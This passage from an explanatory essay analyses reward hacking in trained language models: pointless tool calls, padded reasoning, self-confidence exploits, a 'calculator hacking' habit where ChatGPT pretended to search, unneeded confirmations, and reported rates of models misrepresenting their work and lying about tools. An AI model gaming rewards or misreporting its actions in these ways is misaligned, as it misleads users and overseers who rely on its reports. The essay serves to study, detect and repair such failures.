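Some cases fall in between. The same list describes a robot hand that was rewarded when a human evaluator, watching through a camera, believed it had grasped an object. It learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only seemed to be holding it. The hand controlled what the evaluator saw without altering the camera or the evaluator's judgement. Faulty sensors raise a related problem. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) cites several studies of agents in small grid worlds whose sensors report the wrong reward. Such an agent may be drawn to the places where its sensor is wrong, even though it didn't damage the sensor.

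A useful test is whether the behaviour would still score well if the agent could neither change the scoring program nor mislead it about what happened. The question bots, the bicycle and the boat would keep their scores. The robot hand would lose its score, and so would GenProg in the task with the stored answers.

The two problems need different remedies. The dialogue bots could produce only words, so they could not tamper with their scoring program, and locking it away would not have stopped their empty questions. A more careful definition of a good reply would not protect a file that an agent can delete. A language model that can run commands on the computer that scores it may be able to both exploit a poor definition and tamper with the scoring.

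## Do today's language models game rewards of this kind?

Many current language models can make tool calls while they work on an answer, such as running commands or code, searching the web, or enlarging part of an image. The model writes a short request, and another program carries it out. The model controls whether it makes a call, so a reward for tool calls resembles the 2019 reward for questions. A program can easily count tool calls or questions, but the count doesn't show whether they were useful.

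### Tool calls that cost nothing

Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy Is Enough*, trained models to answer chemistry questions with tools. A typical question required looking up a compound's database number and using it to find the compound's molecular weight. Each question came with a reference list of the tool calls it needed, 3.15 on average. One version of the reward was recall, the share of the needed calls that the model made with the right arguments. Extra calls didn't lower this reward, and the final answer didn't affect it.

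After 100 training steps, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters made 18.33 calls per question. About half of them repeated a tool it had already used. In 97 per cent of episodes it ran out of turns without answering at all. (The limit was 16 turns, so the model presumably made several calls in some turns, although its instructions asked for one at a time.)

Training raised the model's recall, the measure it was trained on, from 86 to 98 per cent of the needed tools. The model achieved this by calling nearly every tool, so the share of its calls that were needed fell from 85 to 20 per cent.

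The repeated calls are harder to explain. A question bot earned its 0.157 again every time it repeated a question, but recall counts each needed call only once, so this model earned nothing for a repeat. The likely cause is credit assignment. GRPO makes everything the model wrote in its higher-scoring attempts more probable. Attempts with more calls were more likely to include all the needed ones, so training would have strengthened the habit of calling tools, even when the calls were useless. Stopping to answer earned nothing, so the reward did not discourage extra calls. When the researchers penalized surplus calls, the average fell to about 3.1 calls and the model always finished.

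They left out their main system's supervised warm-up so that only the reward would shape the model's behaviour. A model that has already learned from good examples might take longer to start behaving the same way.

Unpenalised attempts had a similar effect when Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to zoom into images, rotate them and draw on them (*Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*). In one version of the first training stage, a program compared the model's tool use at each step with the correct operation, and the reward was the best score in the episode. If each careless crop had a 20 per cent chance of catching the right part of the image, five crops would catch it at least once 67 per cent of the time, and ten would do so 89 per cent of the time. The model had up to ten tool turns and no penalty for failures, and it made a great many calls, many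 of them redundant.

### Does it help to pay only for correct answers?

Dong and colleagues also tested a reward from an earlier system, DeepEyes, which gives a bonus for using at least one tool, but only if the final answer is correct. Even so, the model's tool calls were often noisy or redundant, and it often answered before using the tool.

The bonus makes pointless tool calls worthwhile because it doesn't depend on whether the tool contributed to the answer. A correct answer earns 1, plus a bonus of 1 if the model called a tool. Suppose the model can answer 60 per cent of questions from the original image. It earns 0.6 on average with no tools, and 1.2 with one pointless call per question. If it learns to use the tool well and answers 70 per cent correctly, it earns 1.4. The pointless call therefore provides three-quarters of the increase in reward that the model would get from learning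 to use the tool well.

The evidence that the model answered first comes from example transcripts, so we don't know how often it did so. Compared with a reward for correct answers and format alone, the bonus raised the score on rotated documents from 62.6 to 71.1, but lowered the score on one test with high-resolution images from 92.2 to 84.3.

Researchers also disagree about how strongly such a bonus encourages tool use. Dong and colleagues saw only a modest increase in tool calls, while *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) reports that a model trained with a DeepEyes-style bonus quickly came to rely more on tools.

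### Too many calls without any payment

Models can overuse tools even when they aren't directly rewarded for using them. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent with 4 billion parameters that was rewarded only for how closely its answer matched the correct one. It still searched far more than it needed to, often with almost the same query, and didn't become more accurate. Verma's explanation is that an extra search sometimes helps and rarely hurts, so the habit grows unless something discourages it. This is one person's account of one run, without figures for the number of searches, so it is weak evidence about how often the problem occurs.

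Verma also trained the agent on a reward that summed five terms. One rewarded correct answers and another rewarded "grounding", meaning that the words of the answer appeared in the text the agent had retrieved. The other three penalised excessive searching, repeated queries and malformed calls. The agent now searched about once per question, and its grounding score reached about 88 per cent. But the share of held-out questions it answered exactly right fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent while the training reward rose.

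The agent could earn most of these points without getting the answer right. It could satisfy the grounding term by copying a phrase from a retrieved page, even if the phrase didn't answer the question. It could avoid the penalties by doing little. Verma's early tests used only about 36 questions per dataset, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

Rewarding correct answers can also reduce tool use. In *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model received 80 per cent of its reward for correct answers and 20 per cent for correct formatting. Its use of image tools collapsed during training. Perhaps the difference is that a search agent often needs facts it doesn't know, while a visual model already has the picture and can try to answer directly.

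Designers can even accidentally reward a model for avoiding tools. *S1-VL* (2026) describes a scientific model whose reward included a score for tool use. An answer with no tool calls received a perfect score, presumably because it contained no faulty calls, while each call added a step that could go wrong. The model learned never to call a tool. Doing nothing is the easiest behaviour to produce at will, so the model could trigger this reward at least as easily as the one for questions.

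The remedy included a bonus for calling at least one tool, which the model can also trigger by itself. The remedy stopped the model from avoiding tools. The first call earns the whole bonus, so the bonus gives the model no reason to make a second.

| Training run | What earned the reward | What an extra call could add | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dariani and colleagues, recall | Making the needed calls | A needed call that was still missing | 18.33 calls per question |
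| Dong and colleagues, best score | The best tool use in the episode | A better score than the best so far | Many redundant calls |
| Dong and colleagues, bonus | A correct answer, with a bonus for using a tool | The bonus, for the first call only | Noisy calls, often after the answer |
| Verma, answers only | A correct answer | A better chance of being correct | Too many searches |
| *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* | A correct answer and correct formatting | A better chance of being correct | Tool use collapsed |
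| *S1-VL*, first version | Several terms, with a perfect tool score for no calls | Nothing for the tool score, which it could lower | No calls |
| *S1-VL*, revised version | Several terms, with a bonus for using a tool | The bonus, for the first call only | Tool use recovered |

### Searches that don't affect the answer

A model can make a normal number of tool calls without using any of the results. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines "tool-call hacking" as earning a high reward for correct formatting and answers while the reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return. To detect it, an evaluator can change the retrieved text in a way that should affect the model's reasoning and answer. If neither changes, the model wasn't relying on the search.

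Ma and colleagues apply the term only to tools that retrieve information. A model that ignores its calculator will often get a sum wrong and earn less reward for correct answers, but one that ignores a search result may still answer correctly from memory. It then gets the same reward as if it had used the result. A user who sees the search and trusts the answer more because of it can't tell that the model ignored what it found.

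ChatGPT did something similar. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the model sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call this "calculator hacking" in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). It was the only significant new kind of misaligned behaviour they knew of in ChatGPT traffic across the GPT-5 releases they studied. An earlier OpenAI post, *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations* (2025), traced it to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool.

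If that diagnosis is right, this was a self-triggered reward that nobody had designed. The model could open the browser at any time, and a trivial sum was about the least work it could do there. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists what appears to be the same behaviour as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". That name suggests the model may also have had an incentive to avoid reading real search results, because it might then have to cite them.

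The behaviour is rare, but it continued after it was discovered. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.2 and 35.2 in GPT-5.4 (about one reply in 2,800). They had predicted a rate of only 1.7 for GPT-5.4 before comparing their forecasts with real traffic. They attribute most of the error to differences between their simulation and the real product. It is unclear why the rate tripled between the two models.

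The same measurements include a behaviour closer to that of the 2019 question bots. GPT-5.1 sometimes asked users for confirmations it didn't need, and OpenAI has since tracked this as a form of deceptive behaviour. "Confirmation hacking", which seems to be the same behaviour, fell from 45.0 cases per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.2 to 17.6 in GPT-5.4. These figures don't show which reward, if any, caused it.

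### Making reasoning longer by repeating it

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and longer reasoning often helps with hard problems. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), Yeo, Tong and colleagues gave a model a larger reward for correct answers when its reasoning was short. They also reduced the penalty for wrong answers when the reasoning was long, to encourage the model to keep thinking about problems it couldn't yet solve. With enough training, the model began to lengthen its reasoning on hard problems by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them.

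To see why, suppose a correct answer earns 1, and a wrong one loses 1 if it is short and nothing if it reaches the length limit. A model that solves 10 per cent of the hard problems and keeps its answers short earns 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 on average. Doubling its success rate without writing more raises this to 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Padding every wrong answer to the limit without solving more problems raises it to 0.1. Padding therefore gains 0.9, four and a half times the 0.2 gained by doubling the success rate, and it is much easier to learn.

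The reward also included correctness, which was probably the larger influence on easy problems. As problems get harder for the model, length accounts for more of the reward it can get. A designer who looks at average accuracy could miss the padding, because it is concentrated on problems the model was getting wrong anyway.

Length is also a less precise signal in reasoning than in small talk. Users can see a chatbot's rambling reply and complain, but many products hide or summarise the reasoning. Repetition in the reasoning uses extra computing time, and people who read only the answer may not notice it.

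### Rewarding a model for being sure of itself

Some researchers have tried to train models without correct answers by using the model's own confidence as the reward. This reward is almost completely self-triggered, since it doesn't depend on a user, a tool or a known solution. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), Zhao, Kang and colleagues measured confidence as

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{KL}[\,U \,\|\, p_i\,]$$

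Here *n* is the number of tokens in the answer, *pᵢ* is the model's set of probabilities for token *i*, and *U* gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The score is zero if every *pᵢ* equals *U*, and it grows as the model becomes more certain. With a vocabulary of two tokens, probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent give a score of 0.51, and probabilities of 99 and 1 per cent give 1.61.

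Surprisingly, models trained on maths problems with the confidence reward did about as well on maths tests as models trained with correct answers. This can happen if a model tends to be more confident when it is right, because training then makes it favour lines of reasoning that it already handles well.

The researchers also tried measuring confidence with a fixed copy of the starting model. After about 100 updates, the model being trained began to exploit this by adding a second problem, one it had already solved, to the end of its answer. Answers suddenly became longer and accuracy collapsed.

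The trick works because the score is an average over tokens. If 100 tokens of uncertain reasoning average 0.51, and the model adds 100 tokens of easy text that average 1.61, the whole answer scores 1.06, even though the reasoning about the problem hasn't changed.

In the same experiments, this didn't happen when the model being trained also supplied the confidence scores. One might expect the opposite, and CIGAsk, for example, keeps its measuring model fixed so that the bot can't influence it. Possibly, a fixed scorer lets the policy keep getting better at one trick, whereas a changing scorer may stop rewarding that trick before the policy comes to rely on it.

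But a changing scorer can work early in training and still be gamed later. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a model for agreeing with the most common of its own answers to the same problem. Accuracy improved at first, but longer training led to reward hacking and a sudden collapse. A model that gives the same answer to every problem always agrees with itself, so it can earn the highest possible reward without doing any mathematics.

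### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

A habit can earn a reward even if nobody wrote a rule to reward it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The numbers rose again with GPT-5.4.

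The company found the main cause in a feature that let users choose a personality. One option, "Nerdy", was meant to be playful and enthusiastic, and training included a reward for responses that matched that style. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

To find the reward responsible, OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2 per cent of the datasets checked, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to answers that contained them. Answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the word itself caused the higher scores. Either way, training makes a word more probable if it regularly appears in high-scoring answers.

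Creature metaphors are a sign of playfulness in roughly the way that question marks are a sign of attentiveness. Both tend to accompany the quality the designers wanted, and a model can easily add them to almost any reply. The main difference is that anyone who read the 2019 question rule could predict what a bot would do to satisfy it, while the preference for goblins was hidden in a reward for style. OpenAI noticed the habit before it found the cause.

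The habit also spread to replies outside the Nerdy setting, although the reward applied only within it. During training, mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, as we would expect if training raised the word's logit by the same amount everywhere. Adding about 1.1 to a logit roughly triples a small probability, so a rate of 1 in 1,000 becomes 3 in 1,000, and 1 in 100,000 becomes 3 in 100,000. This is only one possible mechanism, and OpenAI describes another that could add to it. Developers reuse some of a model's outputs as examples for later training, and examples that mention goblins teach the habit directly, even to a model that never receives the original reward.

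OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy setting. For Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI resorted to instructing the model to avoid mentioning goblins.

A few mentions of goblins do little harm, but the case shows that removing a faulty reward may not remove what the model learned from it, especially once the model's outputs have entered the data for the next model. Calculator hacking could have persisted after GPT-5.1 in the same way, but no one has published a test of this.

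### What do broad measurements of misbehaviour add?

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's replies to ChatGPT users. The model fabricated facts in 322 of every 100,000 replies, misrepresented what work it had completed in 259 and lied about its tools in 207. Each was at least five times as common as calculator hacking.

None of these rates shows what caused the behaviour. A model might misrepresent its work because training rewarded something it could produce at will, because a faulty test accepted wrong solutions, or because it imitated examples of misrepresentation. To separate these causes, someone would have to train the same model with and without a particular reward, as Dariani and colleagues did on a small scale.

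The sample also left out Codex, where a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls. We therefore can't use these rates to estimate how often coding agents misbehave. Another language model labelled the replies, so the rates also depend on how well it recognised each behaviour.

A single overall rate would hide habits that change in opposite directions. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, lying about tools more than tripled, from 65 cases per 100,000 replies, while unnecessary confirmations became less common. Some of the behaviour that self-triggered rewards produce also isn't cheating. A model could end every reply with an empty question, or put a goblin in every metaphor, and still get a perfect score on a test of cheating.

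## How can such a reward be tested and repaired?

Designers can catch many self-triggered rewards before training by working out what a reply that ignores the user would earn. Under the question reward, "what?" earns the maximum of 1 on every turn, so a more attentive reply can't earn more.

The test also works on a sum of rewards. Saleh and colleagues combined five rewards partly to make them harder to exploit. A bot that always writes "what?" gets the full question reward. It loses nothing for repetition, because that penalty exempts question words, and "what?" is hardly toxic. The question, repetition and toxicity terms carry 80 per cent of the weight. In the 2020 sum of Jaques and colleagues, "what?" also earns the full question reward, and a one-word reply can't repeat a word within itself. It avoids the penalty for repetition across the conversation too if "what" is one of the stop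 words the program ignores, as it is on most standard lists. These three terms carry 40 per cent of the weight.

Other rewards need other fixed behaviours:

| Fixed behaviour | Reward | What it earns |
|---|---|---|
| Write "what?" on every turn | Questions, Jaques and colleagues | The maximum |
| Repeat any sentence of fifteen tokens | Reply length, Cho and colleagues | The maximum |
| Copy the user's message | Similarity, Jaques and colleagues | The maximum, or close to it |
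| Call every available tool once | Share of the needed tools called, Dariani and colleagues | The maximum |
| Call no tools | Tool score, first version of *S1-VL* | The maximum |

A laughter reward does better on this test, but if it looks for the string "ha", a confused user who replies "what?" will also trigger it, because "what" contains "ha".

A reward can be useful even if a fixed reply gets a full score. A bot that always writes "ok" gets full marks for not swearing, which is sensible to reward, but some other term has to give the bot a reason to say more. A low score for a fixed reply doesn't prove that the reward is safe. A penalty for repeating a sentence would lower the score of a bot that always writes "what?", but not of one that rotates through ten empty questions.

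### Do liked replies score higher than disliked ones?

Designers can also test a reward on old conversations by checking whether it matches users' votes, as Jaques and colleagues did in 2020. It is unclear whether the question reward passed. The team write in the main text that they trained on the rewards that matched the votes, and they kept the question reward at its weight of 0.10, but their appendix doesn't list it among the rewards that matched. They also left the bot's own laughter out of the final sum, although it did match. They chose the weights by hand after chatting with the bots, and tried only three sets.

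They also trained a bot on most of these rewards separately, so we can check whether passing the test predicted a good bot. The six bots trained on rewards that matched the votes averaged a total rating of 13.94, while the question bot scored 14.05. The six include both the best and the worst bot of the group. Each rating is uncertain by about two points, so this is weak evidence, but there is no sign that the rewards that matched the votes were better.

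One reason may be that votes on old replies can't separate cause from effect. A bot may sound cheerful because the conversation is already going well. Setting the behaviour directly, as See and colleagues did with their question rates, is a better test, but it requires new conversations for every reward.

### Which shortcuts does a model find first?

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known flaws in a reward to see how gaming develops. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow instructions or answer health questions. An AI judge scored the quality of each answer, and another added 0.5 if the answer contained a planted feature: certain words, a blessing, praise for itself or a particular layout. They recorded the two scores separately so they could see when the total rose but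 the quality score did not.

Gaming appeared in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. Gaming can also lower performance. On a test of health questions, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted flaw, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

Features that tended to accompany good answers were usually the first to be exploited. The team measured this association over the first 60 steps, before any gaming, by dividing the odds that a good answer had the feature by the odds that a poor one did. For example, if 40 per cent of good answers and 25 per cent of poor ones contain a blessing, the ratio is (0.4/0.6) / (0.25/0.75) = 2. Gaming started at steps 68 and 116 in the two runs with ratios above 1, and at steps 478 and 460 in the two with the lowest ratios, 0.53 and 0.57.

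A reward passes the vote test if the behaviour it rewards is more common in liked replies, but in these runs the model was quickest to exploit that kind of behaviour. Training on quality probably makes the behaviour more common along with good answers, which gives the model more chances to collect the bonus. Six runs are too few to be sure of the pattern.

Another quick test is to ask the untrained model to produce the rewarded behaviour. In Wang and colleagues' test, the model succeeded at least 95 per cent of the time for words, blessings and self-praise, but only 66 per cent for the layout. The layout was also the only feature that spread slowly once gaming had begun, taking about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 per cent of high-scoring answers whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1. Almost any chatbot can write "what?" on request, so this test would have predicted that gaming of the question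 reward would spread quickly.

### What should designers watch during training?

The total reward can hide gaming. Suppose a bot trained on the 2019 sum goes from asking a question in 30 per cent of its replies to asking one in every reply. This adds 0.7 × 0.157, or about 0.11, to its average reward. If users' answers also become half a word shorter, the bot loses 0.074 at a weight of 0.148 per word. The total still rises, so a designer who plots only the total sees progress. Plotting each term separately would show the question term at its ceiling and users writing less.

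Plotting each reward separately shows which rewards a bot is collecting, but not whether the bot is any good. When Saleh and colleagues did this, their worst bot scored highest on the question reward. It kept repeating one question, so counting how many different replies it gave would have exposed the problem.

It also helps to check progress towards the goal with a separate measure, which is useful only as long as it stays out of the reward. Saleh and colleagues rewarded low toxicity as scored by a classifier, then counted swear words in replies to 10,000 test messages. Training cut the share of replies that contained swearing from 1.5 per cent to less than 0.5 per cent. The count might not have fallen if the bot had only learned to fool the classifier, but counting swear words misses polite insults. If the reward is for asking questions, a similar check might be how often the bot's next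 reply takes up the user's answer.

Fresh human ratings are the most direct check, but they are expensive. In the 2020 study, 40 ratings of the starting model gave its total an uncertainty of about ±1.9 points. Reducing this to ±0.5 would take about 600 ratings, as many as the team collected for all its bots. Small samples can therefore reveal a collapse like Batch Q's but will miss a gradual decline.

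Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that looks for gaming in training logs. It has access to the prompts, answers, total scores and scoring criteria, but not the separate quality scores or the planted feature. It compares early answers with late ones, proposes what the shortcut might be, counts how often it occurs and narrows down when it started. The table compares the start dates estimated by the better of the agent's two versions with those the team calculated from the hidden scores. The ranges show how far the team's dates move under different thresholds.

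| Planted feature | Task | Start of gaming (range) | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 (478–492) | 482 |
| Certain words | Instructions | 116 (115–161) | 132 |
| Layout | Instructions | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
| Certain words | Health | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
| Blessings | Health | 68 (68–79) | 75 |
| Self-praise | Health | 460 (460–466) | 454 |

The agent was off by 20 steps on average, and four of its six estimates fell within the range. General coding agents were off by 33 to 70 steps. Simpler monitors, which read each step on its own, missed the gaming entirely in three of the six runs.

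All six runs contained gaming, so the comparison can't show how often the agent raises a false alarm. Each run also had only one planted flaw, whereas a real reward may have several. The agent compares early answers with late ones, so it is better suited to finding out when a run went wrong than to stopping it in time.

### Combining rewards that conflict

Saleh and colleagues also trained bots on all five rewards at once. The total scores from users were 13.84 for the REINFORCE bot, 14.27 for the starting network and 14.49 for the VHRL bot. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but a lead of 0.22 is far too small to show that VHRL improved on the starting network.

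For REINFORCE, combining the rewards seems to have prevented the worst failure. The REINFORCE bot trained on questions alone had a corrected total of 11.23. For VHRL, the bot trained on questions alone scored 15.48, higher than the 14.49 for the bot trained on all five rewards. The single-reward and combined bots were rated in separate studies, so these comparisons are rough. They suggest that combining rewards helps a learner that would otherwise collapse, but doesn't necessarily produce better conversation.

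The REINFORCE bot scored 3.67 for diversity with all five rewards, compared with 4.43 for the starting network, even though half the weight was on avoiding repetition. The "what?" test shows that the terms also conflicted less than they could have. Removing the exemption for question words would fix that gap, but nearly all the weight would still be on the bot's own text, so the bot could earn a high reward by varying its empty questions.

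### Charging for excess

A reward that counts useful actions needs some cost for useless ones. Dariani and colleagues provided this by replacing recall, the share of needed tool calls that the model made, with a score that also includes precision, the share of its calls that were needed:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a question needs three calls. A model that makes those three and 15 others has a recall of 1 but a precision of 1/6, so its F1 is 0.29. A model that makes only the three needed calls has an F1 of 1.

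The untrained model's F1 for choosing tools was 85.62 out of 100. Training with the recall reward lowered it to 32.82, while training with a reward that included precision raised it to 95.38. This comparison slightly overstates the effect of adding precision, because the new reward also stopped checking the arguments of each call. A version that still checked them reached 92.11. With precision included, the model called 90 per cent of the needed tools, down from 98 per cent with the recall reward.

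This reward doesn't depend on the final answer. After further reinforcement learning, a Llama model that had already learned from examples improved its F1 from 94.75 to 95.93, but its share of correct answers fell from 69.5 to 64.0 per cent. The drop amounts to 11 questions out of 200, which could be chance, and a Qwen model's answers improved. Rewarding the model for including the tools' results in its answer didn't help much, because the program counted only exact matches. While 92 per cent of the numbers were within 1 per cent of the right value, 57 per cent matched exactly.

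A charge for excess can also be too strict. Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, allowed some spare calls before charging for more:

$$R_{\text{efficiency}} = -0.5 \times \frac{\max(0,\ n - B)}{B}$$

Here *n* is the number of calls and B is the budget, which is 1.5 times the number of calls the task needs, rounded up. A task that needs four calls has a budget of six. A model that makes 12 calls on that task gets −0.5, which the term's weight of 0.15 reduces to −0.075.

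On a test of long tool-using conversations, a Qwen model scored 29.0 when trained with this penalty, 25.0 without it, and 22.4 with a strict version whose budget allowed no spare calls. The strict version probably did worse than no penalty because a model sometimes has to explore before it knows which calls it needs. On another test, the strict version did slightly better than the other two.

The model can still make two calls without penalty on a task that needs four. Another term rewards it for choosing the right tools, and repeat calls to a needed tool also count. These designs also depend on a list of the calls each task needs, which nobody can write for the questions in a casual conversation.

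### Gates and caps

A gate pays for a behaviour only when the result is good, and a cap limits the total payment. Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LEXIHORIZON*, used both to encourage a search agent to keep looking for information. Their bonus for N tool calls is

$$R_{\text{effort}} = \min(0.005\,N,\ 0.15) \times R_{\text{answer}}$$

The answer reward is 0.9 for a correct answer, less for a partly correct one and zero for a wrong one. The table leaves out penalties for repetition and bad formatting, and a final limit on the total.

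| Answer | Tool calls | Answer reward | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10 | 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.945 |
| Correct | 30 | 0.9 | 0.135 | 1.035 |
| Correct | 100 | 0.9 | 0.135 | 1.035 |
| Half correct | 30 | 0.45 | 0.0675 | 0.5175 |
| Wrong | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Calls beyond the thirtieth don't increase the bonus, and a wrong answer earns none, however long the search. But as with the DeepEyes bonus, the agent can still collect it by making pointless calls on questions it would have answered correctly anyway. If it answers half the questions correctly, adding 30 pointless calls to every question raises its average reward by 0.0675, as much as answering another 7.5 per cent of the questions correctly would.

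The bonus has the most influence on easy questions, where it is least needed. The training method standardises rewards within a group of attempts, as GRPO does, so when every attempt is correct, even a small difference in the bonus determines the whole update. If half the attempts use 10 calls and half use 30, their rewards of 0.945 and 1.035 become −1 and +1. A separate penalty for repeated text should discourage the crudest padding, but not a series of different useless searches.

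Nong and colleagues didn't compare training with and without the gate or the cap, so we don't know how much either one helped. Their trained agent made 54.9 calls per question on average, well above the 30 at which the bonus stops growing. A version trained with the same bonus, but with all its old search results kept in view, averaged only 29.5, so something besides the bonus must affect how long the agent searches.

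The chatbot designers could have capped the 2019 question reward, for example by rewarding no more than one question every two turns. A gate would have been harder to add. Nong and colleagues could multiply their bonus by a score for the correct answer, but the chatbot designers had no comparable score for a good conversation.

### Paying for what a question achieves

The most promising repair is to reward a question for its effect instead of its form. *What does the user want?* (2021) does this for systems that help people with tasks such as finding a restaurant. The system keeps a set of probabilities for each thing it needs to know, such as the user's price range. The reward for a question depends on how much these probabilities change after it, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if every option that was possible before now has zero probability.

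In the paper's example, the system starts with no information about price. It asks, and the user wants "something cheap". The probabilities become 50 per cent cheap, 30 per cent moderate and 20 per cent expensive, which gives a divergence of 1. The system then asks the user to confirm, and the probability of "cheap" rises to 95 per cent, which gives a divergence of 0.22. The final version of the reward is +1 for a divergence of at least 0.2 and −1 for anything less, so both questions earn +1 and a third would earn −1.

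However, the reward measures any change in the probabilities, including a change for the worse. The divergence is the same in both directions, so a confusing question that moved the system from 95 per cent back to 50 would also earn +1. A system could in principle earn more by repeatedly confusing the user and then clearing up the confusion.

The system's structure limits this because only the part that chooses which question to ask receives the information reward. A different part decides whether to ask anything at all. It loses 1 for every turn and gains 20 if the user gets what they wanted, so each extra turn reduces its reward. The part that earns the information reward can't prolong the conversation by itself. This system matched or beat the best earlier methods in most of the simulated settings tested. In the 2019 chatbot, the same network decided both whether to ask and what to ask.

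The reward should measure an action's effect rather than its stated purpose. In *Making Every Tool Call Count*, Long, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model that answers questions about images by cropping them and searching the web. For each training question, a stronger model listed the evidence needed. A judge model then checked whether the trained model's stated purpose for each tool call matched an item on the list, and whether it had obtained that information after the call. The full reward also penalized returning to an item the model had already covered.

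One version rewarded the model only for the stated purpose of its calls. The model made 5.36 calls per question, and its accuracy on search questions fell to 34.6 per cent. With the full reward, it made 1.55 calls and got 59.4 per cent right. A model can always write a sensible purpose, whatever the call returns, so it can trigger that part of the reward almost entirely by itself. The failed version also lacked the penalty for repeated purposes, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. The full reward still depends on the judge, which agreed with human reviewers in 97 of 100 cases, but the model could learn during training to exploit the kinds of cases the judge gets wrong.

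Recent rewards for a chatbot's questions follow the same principle. Wan and colleagues give a chatbot a curiosity reward when its predictions of a user's hidden traits improve. If the chatbot loses as much when a prediction gets worse as it gains when the prediction improves, it can't increase its total reward by making the prediction worse and then better again. But it might earn the reward by asking users about their traits when they would rather get on with the lesson, so it also needs a reward for teaching well.

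CIGAsk, the system that asks clarifying questions about financial tables, measures how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. This may leave a loophole if the simulated user knows that answer. A good clarifying question might raise the answer's probability from 20 to 80 per cent, a log-probability gain of ln 4, or about 1.4. Asking the user for the answer might raise it from 1 to 99 per cent, a gain of about 4.6. Designers can close this loophole by giving the simulated user only what a real user would know.

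All these rewards require something to check the user's reply against, such as a restaurant preference, a known trait or a correct answer, and small talk usually doesn't provide one. A designer could instead reward the bot for using the user's answer in its next reply, so that just repeating a question wouldn't earn the reward. But if a program checks this by looking for shared words, the bot can earn the reward by writing "You like reading books? What else do you like?" and then doing the same with the next answer.
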